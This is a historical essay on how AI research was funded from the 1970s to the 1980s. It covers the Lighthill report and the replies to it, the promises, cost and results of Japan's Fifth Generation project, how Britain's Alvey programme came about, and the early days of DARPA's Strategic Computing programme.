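Programmers reduced the search with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who commented on the report, gave the example of looking for a letter from the SRC in the file marked "SRC". Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but objected that people had supplied them. In chess, for instance, people had worked out how to judge a position, and the computer added only speed and reliability. He thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn from a large store of knowledge before the end of the 20th century. He was right, though he did not make predictions beyond 2000.

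### Lighthill on exaggerated forecasts

Broken promises were a smaller part of Lighthill's argument than one might expect. He wrote that AI researchers had entered the field with high hopes that were "very far from having been realised". He also wrote that some had made public predictions that went beyond what most researchers believed, and that the others were embarrassed when those predictions failed.

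Lighthill also gave examples of predictions from letters that scientists had sent him. One was that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a human being. Another was that machines would exceed human intelligence by 2000. He described the scientists as able and respected but did not name them, so it would be wrong to assume that Michie was one of them. When people made such predictions in 1972, he argued, it was fair to check how earlier ones had turned out.

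So AI researchers' promises counted against the field, but mainly as evidence about the researchers' judgement. Most of Lighthill's argument did not depend on these promises, including his complaints that category B had no clear purpose and that its methods did not scale.

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but he predicted that category B would gradually lose prestige and then money, and that AI would split in two over the next 25 years. Because he was advising the body that awarded the grants, his prediction could itself affect funding.

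### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the main defence. He argued that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to discover how any system could behave intelligently. Workers on automation had to find the cheapest solution to a practical problem, and students of the brain had to reproduce its quirks and mistakes. Basic researchers were free to look for general principles, and he said they had produced most of the ideas and programming languages that the other two groups used. He thought the wilder forecasts were irrelevant to the value of the field's achievements.

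Lighthill had also speculated, half-seriously, that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives were irrelevant to the value of the work.

But even Sutherland, the field's main defender, had a low opinion of British AI. He wrote that the country had little first-class basic research and that much of its work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because there were too few good people to use it. An official who wanted to refuse Edinburgh money could have quoted these criticisms. Sutherland wanted the SRC to send young researchers to America, buy a PDP-10 and give generous support for five to seven years to anyone capable of a real contribution.

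Needham mostly agreed with Lighthill. He pointed out that several ideas Sutherland credited to AI were older or came from elsewhere, and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. Still, he thought it would be disastrous either to stop supporting AI or to give it "privileged access to the money tap".

Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague, agreed with Lighthill about robots and automation. He believed that the main scientific value of AI was what it could reveal about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work. Unlike Lighthill, he cared more about the mind's "software" than about the anatomy of the brain. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research.

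That left Michie to defend the laboratory. He complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans' work and named them in the report, but had not consulted them. He also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robots. Michie compared a robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He argued that aerodynamics, rather than the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of birds, and he believed that AI researchers were working towards a similar theory of intelligence. The comparison suited Lighthill, who had run an aircraft research centre, though Michie conceded that AI's theory was still primitive.

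In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected, much as Sutherland had, that Lighthill's categories had no place for what McCarthy considered the field's main work, the study of problem-solving itself, whether by brains or machines. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to control it. He also argued that the automatic landing system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that an aircraft would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it.

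McCarthy wrote that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he also criticized the field himself. He said researchers too often published papers announcing that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Others, he said, had invented a general scheme for intelligence and predicted in print what it would achieve by a certain date. He wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

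In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy at the Royal Institution in London for BBC television. McCarthy later recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, according to McCarthy. The BBC cut this exchange from the broadcast, which McCarthy regretted because he thought it would have shown viewers how quickly Lighthill gave up on a science. The SRC had received the report about a year earlier, so the debate is unlikely to have influenced its first response.

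### What happened to the money

There seems to be no published series of SRC grants for AI in these years, either nationally or by laboratory. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research "dried up quickly", and Howe writes that the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the academic establishment that lasted a decade. Neither gives a funding figure for any year before or after 1973. Howe's statement appears almost word for word in the overview to the online edition of the report, so Howe and the overview should count as one piece of evidence.

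Grant and price figures in Hansard show that inflation reduced the purchasing power of all the SRC's grants in the mid-1970s. If a laboratory's SRC funding fell only in line with the council's total, it did no worse than other grant holders, and the Lighthill report is not needed to explain its losses. Only a larger fall would suggest that the SRC had turned against AI, and nobody has shown how much AI laboratories' SRC funding fell.

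The best indirect evidence is what researchers at Edinburgh worked on. Howe lists robotics and language among the main achievements of the decade before the report, and automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation for the decade after. Robotics returns only after 1983, when the government's Alvey programme brought in new money. This is roughly what one would expect if the SRC had stopped paying for the work that Lighthill disliked.

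Howe's account is still weak evidence about grants, because he was describing the department that remained after Michie moved to a separate unit, and some of the robot work may have moved with him. Lighthill also did not condemn all of that work. FREDDY II assembled objects, and Lighthill thought factory assembly was one of the most promising uses of automation and wrote approvingly of a £40 million Japanese research programme devoted to it.

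Staff numbers are even harder to interpret. The department had only four academic staff when the Alvey programme began, and used the programme's money to grow to 15. But Longuet-Higgins had left for Sussex in 1974, the first head of the new department had retired in 1977, and two leading theorists had moved to computer science in 1979. British universities also paid most of their lecturers from their own funds, so a small department had not necessarily lost its research grants.

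Quarrels among Edinburgh's senior staff may have caused both the Lighthill report and the reorganisation that followed it. In 1974 a university committee recommended closing the school that the university had created in 1970. The reorganisation put most of the remaining researchers in a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and Michie in a unit of his own. Howe says the school was closed because it had failed to reduce tension among its senior staff. The university had already reorganised them once, more than a year before Flowers wrote to Lighthill, and might well have done so again without Lighthill's report.

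In 1972 a panel of computing specialists advising the SRC's Computing Science Committee also recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. If the SRC then cut AI's funding, it chose the advice of Lighthill, an outsider who had spent 39 days on the subject, over that of the panel. The SRC may already have had doubts about the field, in which case the report gave it a respectable reason for a cut it was already inclined to make.

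The report probably reduced support for general AI research in Britain, and for Michie's robotics in particular, though nobody can now say by how much. British AI research continued. In the decade after the report, David Warren developed Edinburgh's version of the programming language Prolog, which later influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. The new department also began teaching undergraduates, which Michie's had never done.

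### Lighthill's defence

In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reported on British AI again. This time they recommended strengthening Edinburgh, with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". John Kingman, then chairman of the SRC's successor, wrote to Lighthill. Lighthill replied in November and defended what he had done ten years earlier.

In the letter, which Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He said the atmosphere created by the report had let the university reorganise the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He suggested that Kingman ask the head of the university, and added that the previous head, Swann, had taken the same view. Michie accepted early retirement that year.

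Lighthill had an obvious interest in this account, and it fits poorly with the view of Needham, who had supported him in 1973 but now thought Edinburgh needed much more staff and equipment. The letter is still useful evidence because Lighthill was claiming credit for pushing Michie aside. It does not prove Haigh's claim that this had been the purpose all along, since people often come to believe afterwards that they intended a result they like.

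In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie agreed that the report had rearranged the field but thought the result was a disaster. He called it a "shotgun divorce" between researchers who studied the mind and those who built practical systems. At Edinburgh, the two groups were already trying to separate in 1973, and Gregory had left. Michie's complaint makes more sense for Britain as a whole, where students and grants might otherwise have kept the two groups in contact.

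### Did it cut AI funding abroad?

Howe thinks the report damaged confidence in America too, though less than in Britain. In May 1973 Nils Nilsson and ten others from four American institutions wrote to Flowers about it, and a colleague of Nilsson's did the same two weeks later. But these were AI researchers rather than funding officials, and Howe names no American official who acted on the report.

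Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, doubts that an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have caused an international collapse in funding. The Mansfield Amendment had become law almost two years before Flowers wrote to Lighthill, and ARPA already had its own reasons to ask for more practical results. A large effect is also unlikely because American AI research was, by Michie's estimate, at least twenty times the size of Britain's. An American official who wanted to quote an adverse review could also use the ALPAC report, as Lighthill had done.

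## What did Japan's Fifth Generation project promise, cost and deliver?

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began funding the development of a new kind of computer, designed for reasoning rather than arithmetic. Many people abroad thought the project showed that Japan was about to overtake their countries in AI, and Britain and the United States soon had programmes of their own. Some of the Japanese planners' claims were more cautious than foreigners believed, but others were just as bold.

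### A ministry study

The project grew out of a study that began in 1979, more than two years before most foreigners heard of it. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body with government and industry backing, set up a committee to work out what computers Japan would need in the 1990s. MITI's Electronics Policy Division organised it. Part of the study's money came from bicycle-racing proceeds, according to JIPDEC's *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究中間成果報告* (1980), an interim summary of the study.

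Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the committee, which included representatives of Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and other manufacturers. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran the information sciences division of the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory, chaired the group on basic theory. He later became director of the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which carried out the project.

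The project's name came from the usual way of numbering computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes, then transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integrated circuits. The planners wanted the fifth generation to change the basic design of computers as well as their components.

The planners also had a political reason. JIPDEC's *第5世代のコンピュータ* (1982), the final summary of the plan, said that Japan had mostly tried to catch up with Western technology, but that Western countries were becoming wary of sharing it, so Japan would have to lead in some field of its own.

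The planners presented their ideas at a conference in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981, which about 100 people from 14 foreign countries attended. They proposed machines with many processors working in parallel on logical inference, and they wanted people to be able to use them by speaking or writing everyday language.

### What is a logical inference per second?

Most programs are lists of instructions that a computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead, and the computer works out which of them answer a question. The planners started from Prolog, a logic programming language that researchers in Marseille, London and Edinburgh had developed in the 1970s. This is a complete Prolog program:

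```
in_japan(tokyo).
in_asia(X) :- in_japan(X).
```

The first line means that Tokyo is in Japan, and the second that anything in Japan is in Asia. To find out whether Tokyo is in Asia, the computer puts "tokyo" in place of X in the second line and looks for a statement that Tokyo is in Japan. It finds one in the first line, so it answers yes. Drawing this conclusion from the rule and the fact is one logical inference.

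The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) estimated that an ordinary computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for one inference and that existing machines ran at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The planners wanted 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

Most of this speed had to come from parallel processing, which suits logic programs because when several rules might lead to an answer, different processors can try them at once. The 1982 plan aimed for about 1,000 processors. Even if they shared the work perfectly, each would need to make at least 100,000 inferences a second, as many as the best machines of the time.

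A computer with a high LIPS figure isn't necessarily intelligent, because nearly all of its inferences may be useless. Even a computer 100,000 times as fast may get only a few steps further in a search, because of the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had described.

### What the planners wrote

Many of the planners' targets were specific enough to test. JIPDEC's 1981 report called for a system that could translate between several languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The system had to be 90% accurate, with people correcting the rest, and cost at most 30% as much as human translation. A question-answering system would have a vocabulary of at least 5,000 words and use at least 10,000 rules. A voice-operated typewriter would handle 10,000 words. The report also set a target for playing the board game Go.

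At least one target became more ambitious after the Tokyo conference. By March 1982 the planners wanted a speech recognition system with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It had to get 95% of words right when several people spoke Japanese carefully, and processing could take no more than three times as long as the speech.

Other passages in the 1981 report were much less precise. The committee expected robots in the 1990s to have senses and intelligence close to those of people. It also saw signs that computers might transform farming and fishing enough to make Japan self-sufficient in food.

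The committee wrote that the machines' intelligence would improve "to approach that of a human being". Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes an almost identical sentence that Moto-oka published in 1982, but with "to match" in place of "to approach". The difference may be an accident of translation, but it matters because foreign readers who came away with the stronger claim could have found it in print.

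Elsewhere the committee was more careful. It said that a series of intermediate steps would ultimately lead to processing comparable to the human brain, and it set more limited targets for the ten years. It also admitted that machine translation had once seemed easy and that research had declined when the problem proved too hard. In 1982 the planners added that the basic research they needed hardly existed yet and that they expected a lot of trial and error.

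The planners aimed high because they believed an ambitious target would encourage original research, though they wanted to keep it economically feasible. They wrote that finding out early that an approach would fail was as important as succeeding. So they seem to have treated at least some of their targets as a way to direct research rather than as forecasts. A foreign official who saw only the list of targets could easily have misread this.

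In January 1982 MITI also started the National Superspeed Computer Project, an eight-year effort to build a machine that could do 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. That project could have threatened American supercomputer makers directly. Gaines writes that much of the foreign press coverage confused it with the Fifth Generation project, although the Fifth Generation machines were not meant to compete with existing supercomputers. ICOT had only 40 research staff at the time, on loan from industry.

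The planners had wanted publicity abroad to "avert misconceptions" about the project and stimulate enthusiasm for it, but much of the considerable attention it received was alarmed.

### Was it a commercial threat?

Garvey describes the Fifth Generation project as the first large national AI effort free from both military influence and corporate profit motives. He argues that it was open, international and meant to serve the public, and that it planned no commercial technologies. In his view, American computer experts nonetheless portrayed it as a threat to the US economy, and policymakers believed them.

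Considerable evidence supports this reading. MITI was a civilian ministry, and the project was planned to end with prototypes rather than products. The planners proposed that interested foreign governments and companies fund and conduct their own research and exchange results regularly with Japan. When the project was ending in 1992, the Japanese government announced that it would make all the results public at home and abroad, according to *제5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (황, 1992), a Korean review of the project's merits and faults.

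Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, go further than Garvey. They write that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal of the project", and that its main purpose was basic research to benefit the international community.

This is hard to reconcile with what the planners wrote. JIPDEC's 1981 report listed four social needs that the new computers were supposed to meet, one of which paired "international competition" with international cooperation. The planners expected the project to make Japan's computer industry more creative and give the country "bargaining power", and they expected the machines to develop into the core computers of the 1990s. They welcomed foreign researchers but wanted a national project so that Japan would be free to decide its course.

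Gaines saw a commercial motive too. He argued that the world's factories could soon make far more computer chips than professional users would need, so manufacturers had to sell to ordinary consumers. Most consumers could not program, but they might buy a computer that understood speech. Gaines doesn't show that MITI reasoned this way, but his explanation fits the planners' emphasis on ease of use.

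Japanese computer companies helped plan the project and lent it their engineers, which suggests it had a commercial purpose even though Garvey is probably right that ICOT did not intend to sell anything. The Americans who called the project a threat had good evidence of Japan's ambitions, but much weaker evidence about how soon a small research institute could harm their industry.

### Fifty-four billion yen

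Estimates of the cost in dollars range from about $320 million to $1 billion. The yen figures vary much less. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives ¥54.15 billion, and the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum gives about ¥54 billion over 11 years. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, an online encyclopedia entry and a weaker source, gives slightly less than ¥57 billion, but over a longer period.

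| Source | Period | Yen | Dollars | Yen per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishikawa | 1982–1992 | 54.15 billion | 416.54 million | 130 |
| IPSJ Computer Museum | 11 years | about 54 billion | not given | – |
| Akarinohon | 1982–1994 | just under 57 billion | about 320 million | about 178 |

The larger yen total has the smaller dollar total because the two were converted at different exchange rates, shown in the last column as the yen figure divided by the dollar figure. The dollar was worth about 250 yen in 1982 and about 130 ten years later. Ishikawa's dollar figure uses a rate from near the end of the project, although MITI had been spending the money since 1982. At 178 yen to the dollar, close to the average for the period, ¥54.15 billion comes to about $304 million.

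The different end dates probably account for the remaining gap between the yen figures. The main project ran for 11 budget years, to March 1993, but Nakamura and Shibuya date its completion to March 1995. Two more years of work on a smaller scale could have added ¥2 billion or ¥3 billion.

So these totals support $400 million only at a late exchange rate, and they don't support $500 million at all. A billion dollars is more than twice the highest figure they support. Higher estimates may include money the planners hoped companies would add, or a sum proposed early on. It is unclear how much MITI first meant to spend, so these totals don't show whether the project got more or less than its planners wanted.

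MITI was already organising the study in 1979, so public claims did not start the project. Funding computing research for a decade was not unusual for the ministry, which had begun a ten-year project on pattern recognition in 1971 with about ¥22 billion.

On present evidence, ordinary ministry budgeting is a better explanation for the larger sum MITI got this time than the planners' promises or the reaction abroad. No known ministry document ties the amount to either. The promises may still have helped, because much of the 1981 report was about energy, the ageing population and low productivity, which mattered to politicians who had no interest in logic programming.

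### What ICOT built

ICOT built five models of parallel machine for logical inference, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, including one with 512 processors and one with 256. The larger had about half the 1,000 processors that planners had in mind in 1982. The museum describes the system as the fastest and largest computer in the world for "knowledge information processing", though few others were trying to build such a machine. About 100 young engineers worked on the project, by Ishikawa's count.

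Foreign specialists who evaluated the project at its end were impressed by the engineering. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited ICOT with showing that logic could serve as a single, efficient framework for designing both machines and software, and praised the "enormous gains" it had demonstrated from parallel processing. Both ideas were central to the plan, and in 1981 it was far from obvious that either would work on this scale.

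Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, put more weight on the project's influence. He wrote that its main effect outside Japan had been to change how governments organised research, particularly in Europe, where companies and universities began to work together much more. He also counted the original plan as an achievement, because reading an early draft had felt like being handed a road map. That is generous, since a plan only sets out what a project intends to do. The influence he describes also came largely from the 1981 conference, before ICOT had built anything.

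The project did much less for ordinary users. It did not give them computers that could hold a natural conversation, the part of the plan that had most impressed people abroad. Its machines did not become the core computers of the 1990s either, because ordinary processors had become so fast and cheap by then that few customers had a reason to buy a special machine for logic.

Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* calls the project a "disastrous failure" that wasted $400 million, and reports that even Japanese users ignored the results. Nakamura and Shibuya conclude instead that it achieved its main objective. They asked whether it influenced academic research, benefited other countries and did work that companies would not have paid for themselves. These are fair questions for basic research, but they leave out the translation, speech and productivity targets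 that the planners set.

ICOT arguably delivered much of the computer science it promised but little of the practical use. The hardware targets mostly required engineering, but natural conversation depended on discoveries that nobody could schedule and that a faster inference machine did not produce.

### The next ten years

MITI was already preparing another large computing project before the Fifth Generation project had closed, which would be surprising if broken promises lead governments to stop paying. According to 황, a committee met on 19 and 20 May 1992 to set up a research partnership called Real World Computing and discussed its direction for the next ten years. The conference on the Fifth Generation's final results opened on 1 June, and Bibel dated his evaluation 4 June. The final evaluations therefore came too late to explain the decision to prepare a successor, although officials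 had been able to watch ICOT's progress for years.

MITI changed the kind of research it paid for. Akarinohon describes the successor, sometimes called the Sixth Generation, as a neural network project with a similar level of funding. A logic program, unlike a neural network, needs people to write its rules. According to the same entry, the Fifth Generation research lost momentum once the project ended, but Nakamura and Shibuya believe that the research it started had become able to continue without government money. Logic programming was no longer central to MITI's plans, but large-scale computing research kept its funding.

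## Did Japan's announcement cause Britain's Alvey programme?

The Alvey programme, begun in 1983, funded five years of British computing research, done mostly by companies and universities together. AI was one of its four main subjects. The programme was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, but officials, a politician and several researchers had been pressing for something like it before anyone went to Tokyo. Popular accounts such as Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) present it as Britain's answer to the Japanese project.

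### Plans before Tokyo

In 1981 British companies had about 4% of the world market for information technology, against 19% for Japan and 47% for the United States, according to *The Bureaucratic Imperative* (Ringrose, 1994), a thesis on British policy towards European research. International Computers Limited (ICL), the country's main computer maker, nearly collapsed, and the government had to guarantee £200 million of its credit. The guarantee was awkward for the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who had promised to stop propping up companies. New trade rules also barred the government from favouring ICL when buying computers.

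Paying for research was one of the few ways left to help the industry. Reay Atkinson, who ran the Department of Industry's information technology division, had already recommended it in a paper, "A Strategy for Information Technology". Lord Trenchard, an industry minister, reportedly shouted that "we don't have strategies in this government". In June 1980 the Conservative MP Kenneth Baker called for a national strategy that included a large research programme. He became minister for information technology early in 1981, and the department promised £80 million for research in the field.

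Researchers had their own reasons to want a programme. In September 1981 the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), as the SRC had become, was planning to cut its support for microelectronics by 25% over five years. That figure comes from Keliher's 1987 thesis, *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, which is based on interviews with 61 people. Laurence Clarke of GEC, a large electronics company, chaired the SERC committee that stood to lose the money. He and David Thomas, of one of the council's laboratories, decided to fight the cut by proposing a national programme so large that it would need more money. Thomas had suggested something similar earlier that year. In August, Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski, a logic programming researcher at Imperial College, had met Clarke to discuss a special AI programme.

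Clarke and Thomas had a model in ESPRIT, a European Community programme of joint research by companies and universities. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived it in 1979 and brought 12 large companies together to discuss it in 1980. The Commission published a proposal in May 1982, and governments approved a pilot that December. The American Strategic Computing programme could not have inspired ESPRIT's creation, despite Garvey's claim, because DARPA did not commit money to it until 1983. At most, it could have helped ESPRIT's main phase win approval in February 1984. ESPRIT's influence on Alvey is easier to show. Derek Roberts of GEC, who led the planning of Alvey's microchip research, told Ringrose that the quickest way to write the plan was to edit the ESPRIT one.

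### From Tokyo to Abingdon

Baker sent six people, led by Atkinson, to the Tokyo conference in October 1981, including Roger Needham, who had mostly agreed with Lighthill in 1973. According to Ringrose, Baker hoped for joint ventures between British and Japanese companies. Japanese officials were not interested, but they were keen to recruit British academics, and the visitors feared losing good researchers to Japan. Atkinson remembered coming home "deeply shaken" by how far ahead the Japanese were. The group reported that British companies would make unattractive partners until Britain had put its own industry in order.

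Japan had not offered the partnership Baker wanted. Its planners had proposed that other governments pay for their own research, so Britain did not simply turn down a chance to join the Japanese project.

Clarke still needed money for his committee. The SERC had told him that any more would have to come from the board that advised on dividing the science budget, and to get it he needed a national initiative. In November he wrote to Atkinson suggesting a workshop to plan one. It took place over four days at Abingdon in January 1982, and all six members of the Tokyo mission attended. The participants proposed spending £250 million over five years, with AI as the "single focus". Keliher concludes that the struggle over the SERC's budget had by then become part of a British response to Japan.

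Later that month, at a London hotel, the mission reported to the heads of British computing and electronics companies. Baker told them he was delighted that no journalists were present. The executives wanted a closer study with more say for industry, and some suggested that John Alvey of British Telecom lead it. Many knew him from his years buying equipment for the Ministry of Defence. At this stage, officials and academics were presenting Japan as a threat mainly in private, to people who could act on the claim.

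### The Alvey committee

Alvey's committee began work in April 1982 with no academics. One member said the Abingdon plan had come from "the wrong sort of people", meaning mainly academics. But the members noticed that universities were supposed to do much of the research, and the next day they invited Needham to join.

In July a junior industry minister, John Butcher, told Parliament that Britain supported fifth-generation technology in a "rather fragmentary way" and that the committee would advise on what more was needed (Hansard, 1982). He used the Japanese name for it but justified the inquiry by the technology's importance to British industry and did not mention a Japanese threat.

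The committee's report, published in October, called for about £350 million over five years. It named the Japanese programme as the catalyst for the committee's creation, but its plan, unlike Japan's, did not centre on AI, and the largest share of the money went to microchips. One civil servant told Keliher that the big companies would probably have done this chip work anyway, with their own money or the Ministry of Defence's. GEC, Plessey, ICL and British Telecom all had people on the committee and, on Keliher's provisional figures, became the four largest industrial recipients of Alvey money.

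### Winning over Thatcher

Geoffrey Howe, the chancellor, thought the proposal was "basically a dead duck". Thatcher doubted that companies could work together on research in Britain as they did in Japan, so the Japanese example may have counted against the proposal as well as for it. Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, told Ringrose that he went to Downing Street expecting Thatcher's support and "was taken apart". He then asked Arnold Weinstock, who ran GEC, to assure her that industry would pay its share. She approved the programme two weeks later. A former official told Keliher that Weinstock was only one of many people she listened to.

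Jenkin announced the programme in the Commons on 28 April 1983. The committee had wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects, but Thatcher insisted on 50%. The government would give universities £50 million, which covered their full costs, and pay half of the remaining £300 million, bringing its total to £200 million. Of this, the Department of Industry provided £110 million, the SERC £50 million and the Ministry of Defence £40 million.

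Ringrose writes that none of this was new money and that the three bodies had to find it in their existing budgets. This may be less clear for the Department of Industry, which had negotiated its share with the Treasury in the autumn of 1982, so its budget may already have allowed for Alvey. The grants were certainly extra money for an AI laboratory, but at least some of that money must have been taken from other work.

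### How much did Japan matter?

Ostler (1990), in *The Alvey Programme*, reviewed a history of the programme by its director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen. He wrote that their account showed there was "more to it than a panic reaction" to the Tokyo conference. The earlier plans of Atkinson, Baker and Clarke support his view, as does France's launch of a £225 million programme for computing, telecommunications and electronics in 1979, two years before the conference.

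Atkinson, who had led the mission, told Ringrose that "Alvey was an accident." He put it down to Thatcher's political weakness before the Falklands War, Baker's ambition and the powerful arguments that civil servants made. He did not list Japan, although it was surely among those arguments. Ringrose goes further and argues that officials designed the programme to protect and enlarge their own budgets. In her thesis, she set out to test whether such motives shape policy, so she was looking for them, but several of the officials she interviewed admitted having them.

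Still, the Tokyo conference allowed these people to ask for more money. In September 1981 the SERC was planning cuts and the department had promised £80 million. Four months later, officials and researchers were proposing £250 million. The conference gave Clarke the national cause he needed and brought together people who had been pursuing separate plans. Without it, Britain would probably still have increased its spending on computing research, but more slowly and with a smaller share going to AI.

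### How much reached AI?

Alvey's planners called AI "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems" (IKBS). The table uses figures from Keliher, in millions of pounds.

| Research area | Abingdon plan, January 1982 | Alvey report, October 1982 | Spent by June 1987 | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microchips and their design | 110 | 115 | 132 | 74 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 54 | 33 |
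| IKBS | 30 | 26 | 51 | 33 |
| How people use machines | 5 | 44 | 48 | 32 |
| Demonstration projects | 30 | 58 | 43 | 26 |
| Other | 45 | 39 | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **250** | **352** | **333** | **202** |

The Abingdon group intended all the demonstration projects to use AI, so it set aside £60 million, or 24% of its budget, for the field. The Alvey committee allocated 7% to intelligent knowledge-based systems (IKBS), the programme's term for AI, but the programme eventually spent 15% on it. IKBS had 103 projects, more than any other area, and universities took part in nearly all of them.

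But the IKBS budget also paid for the design of new kinds of computer. According to figures the programme released in 1987, it had spent £34.7 million on IKBS, of which £16.9 million went to this work. That left about £18 million, roughly 9% of the government's £200 million, for everything else, including research on expert systems, language and vision. Other parts of the programme also funded some AI work, so total spending on AI was probably somewhat higher.

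Industry's contribution is much less certain than the government's. Keliher explains that the published figures rest on the assumption that companies matched their grants, which nobody could check. The often-quoted £350 million is therefore partly unverified.

### A new name for AI

Luke Georghiou, who helped write the official evaluation of Alvey, explained on a University of Manchester blog in 2018 that a group of leading AI academics came up with the name IKBS. He said they wanted to escape the stigma of the Lighthill report and to avoid "expert systems", a looser label then in fashion.

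The new name probably fooled no one. Needham, who was a member of both the Tokyo mission and the Alvey committee, knew exactly what it meant. He had complained about the label "artificial intelligence" in 1973, so he may have preferred the new one. The committee still moved AI out of the centre of the plan despite the new name.

An official told Keliher that the Treasury used a "Red Jelly Test" to judge funding proposals without regard to such names. The Treasury replaced the technology's name in a department's proposal with "red jelly". If the argument read just as well, the department had not explained why this technology deserved money more than any other. The Alvey proposals apparently passed, but a better name could not have helped them pass, because the test removed it.

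The label may have helped in a smaller way, by letting officials fund AI without first having to argue that Lighthill had been wrong. But Japan's decision to build a national project around similar research was a much better reason to fund the field, and it came at about the same time, so it is impossible to say how much the label added.

### What the evaluation found

Teams from the universities of Manchester and Sussex studied the programme as it ran, from 1983 to 1990. Georghiou writes that they judged Alvey to have largely met its technical aims, created a large community of researchers, and shown companies and universities how to work together. In AI, it had strengthened university research and given British industry skills it had lacked.

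The technical verdict may be less impressive than it sounds, because a programme with vague aims is easier to call a success. Keliher complained that the programme had no clear overall objectives and that some parts lacked even working targets.

The evaluators were downbeat overall because so little of the research led to products. GEC and Plessey were losing ground to competitors. University researchers were particularly critical of their industrial partners, and few companies were willing or able to use the AI results. A rule requiring British computers held up one project, and someone compared using them to driving a Trabant instead of a Ferrari. Georghiou partly blames the government's refusal to support work close to the market, which left Alvey paying for research but doing little to train people or involve customers.

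### Why the money fell

By February 1987 Alvey had committed all its funds. A committee under Austin Bide, head of the drug company Glaxo, had already proposed a successor costing more than £1 billion over five years, with £425 million from the government. Ministers had still not replied a year after receiving the proposal. GEC abandoned several of its Alvey chip projects, citing the uncertainty.

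The programme that eventually followed had less than £60 million for three years, according to Ostler, who worked in the office that ran it. That is under £20 million a year, compared with an average of £40 million under Alvey, and stricter rules limited how much could go to companies. Ostler also writes that the government cut off 90% of the money for joint research within Britain, but his totals imply a cut of a little over half. Actual spending may have fallen further because companies were slow to take up the funding.

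Ministers had never been comfortable with subsidising industry. In 1987 Kenneth Clarke, who had taken over responsibility for the programme, said that companies should pay more as research got closer to the market. Bide's plan was much closer to the market than Alvey had been. Timothy Walker, who ran the successor programme, gave another reason for stopping. He argued that Alvey had done its job if it had made it easier for companies and universities to work together, and that there was no point in trying again if it had not.

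Disappointment with AI does not explain the cut well. In 1987 the evaluators warned that research teams were breaking up and that Britain could lose much of the benefit, and their final report drew press attention in 1991, long after the decision. Japan was still competing, since the Fifth Generation project had several years left to run. Fear of Japan had helped start the British programme, but it was not enough to keep funding at the same level once ministers had decided that industry should pay.

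## Did alarm about Japan create DARPA's Strategic Computing programme?

Strategic Computing was DARPA's programme to build computers that could see, understand speech and reason, and to put them to military use. The head of DARPA's computing office, IPTO, had been trying to get more money since 1979, before Japan presented its Fifth Generation project in 1981. Congress approved Strategic Computing in December 1983, and some observers took it for the American reply to Japan. DARPA's director had used the Japanese project to argue for the programme in Congress, although he didn't believe that Japan was ahead.

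*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives a detailed account of how the programme began. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its funding, and it never gave Roland and Shiman all the records they asked for. Some of their best evidence comes from interviews with many of the participants about ten years after the events, so it depends on memory.

### A budget that was already growing

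Robert Kahn, an engineer who had done important early work on computer networks, became IPTO's director in 1979. He took the job on condition that the office's budget would grow, and by 1982 it had recovered to $82 million. Before Japan announced anything, Kahn already thought that computer chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances, and that university laboratories had more good people than they had money to support.

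The October 1981 announcement gave him another argument. According to Roland and Shiman, the United States was then ahead of Japan in virtually every important part of computer research. But Japanese companies had already beaten American ones in cars and consumer electronics and were gaining in memory chips, so it was easy to imagine the same thing happening in AI.

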